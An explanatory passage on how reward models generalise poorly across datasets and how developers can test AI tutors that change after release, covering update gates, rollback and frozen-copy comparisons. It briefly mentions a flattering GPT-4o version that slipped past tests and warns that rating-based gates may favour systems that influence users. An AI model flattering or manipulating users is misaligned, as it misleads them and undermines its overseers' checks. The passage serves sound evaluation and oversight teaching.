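A reward model can score well on a random sample of its own data and still predict the user's current preferences poorly. In the earlier example of 1,000 old comparisons and 100 new ones, a model that always predicts a preference for explanations is right on about 75% of a random sample, but on only 20% of the new comparisons. A developer can better estimate the model's future accuracy by training it on earlier comparisons and testing it on later ones.

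In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a dataset's original preference labels, used it to label new comparisons, and trained a larger reward model on those labels. They tested the larger model on the original dataset and on others in the same broad category, helpfulness or harmlessness. One Llama model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset beat the small model that labeled its training data by 1.74 percentage points on UltraFeedback, 5.79 on a second dataset, and only 0.6 on a third.

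With the standard training method, the larger models scored on average 1.01 points below the ceiling set by the original labels on their own dataset, and 6.37 points below it on the others. The small teacher's labels accounted for only 1.15 points of the 6.37-point gap, so most of it would have remained even with the original labels. Le and colleagues reduced the average gap on other datasets to 5.45 points by penalising changes to the model's internal representations. This method was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one model trained this way scored 2.61 points below its teacher on another dataset.

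The shift in this study is between datasets that differ in their prompts, response styles and annotators all at once. The results show that a reward model's high score on familiar data is weak evidence of how well it will predict preferences collected under other conditions, even when both datasets are meant to measure helpfulness. The study doesn't show how well a reward model performs when one person changes their mind.

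### Testing a system that changes after release

A safety test before release covers only the weights and notes the system has at the time, so the tutor a student uses in March may behave very differently from the one the developer tested in September. Testing the model with an empty memory is also weak evidence of how it will behave with a thousand notes.

In its second and third rounds of deployment, one variant in Chen and colleagues' study began producing invalid commands, such as "Deselect select". A quick fix removed those, but the variant still played poorly. Chen and colleagues also suspect that training on the game weakened their models' other abilities, which tests of the game alone would not detect.

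A developer could repeat the tests after every update, but finding rare faults would take many test conversations. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company that updates every five hours, as Cursor can, would need more than 14,000 a day. The tests would still miss faults that appear only with certain kinds of users, unless they included those kinds of users. If every student had a separate adapter, the developer would also have to test each one.

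An update gate is a rule that blocks a new version unless it passes a set of tests. Gates work well for sudden failures such as invalid commands, but they can miss gradual decline if each version only has to match the one before. With an allowance of one point for noise, 20 updates that each make the tutor half a point worse would all pass, and the tutor would end up ten points worse. Also comparing each version with a fixed reference would catch this. A gate also can't block what its tests don't measure, which is how the flattering version of GPT-4o passed. If the gate favours versions with higher user ratings, it may itself select for systems that influence their users.

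Rollback restores an earlier version after a problem appears. It is quick if the developer keeps copies, but it removes useful learning along with the fault. For example, a tutor restored to a version from before the deadline would start explaining again. Restoring the weights also does not delete notes that the faulty version wrote or undo a student's dependence on the tutor. If the developer later retrains on all past conversations, the training data will include those with the faulty version, so the logs need to record which version produced each reply.

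Comparing the live system with a frozen copy helps to detect gradual decline and to separate the system's learning from the user's. But the frozen copy becomes easier to beat as the student changes. After the deadline, answering earns 1 per step and a frozen tutor that still explains earns 0.5, so a live tutor that earns 0.8 looks 60% better even though it falls short of what it could earn. Running the comparison with a real student also loses reward. Giving the frozen tutor a tenth of the next 1,000 steps would lose about 50 points compared with answering throughout.

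A frozen copy is more useful for behaviour that should stay the same, such as solving algebra correctly, being honest about mistakes and refusing dangerous requests. The developer can test these on the same questions after every update and treat any decline as a fault. For the student's changing wishes, agreeing with the old version may be a fault, so the developer needs fresh feedback from the student.
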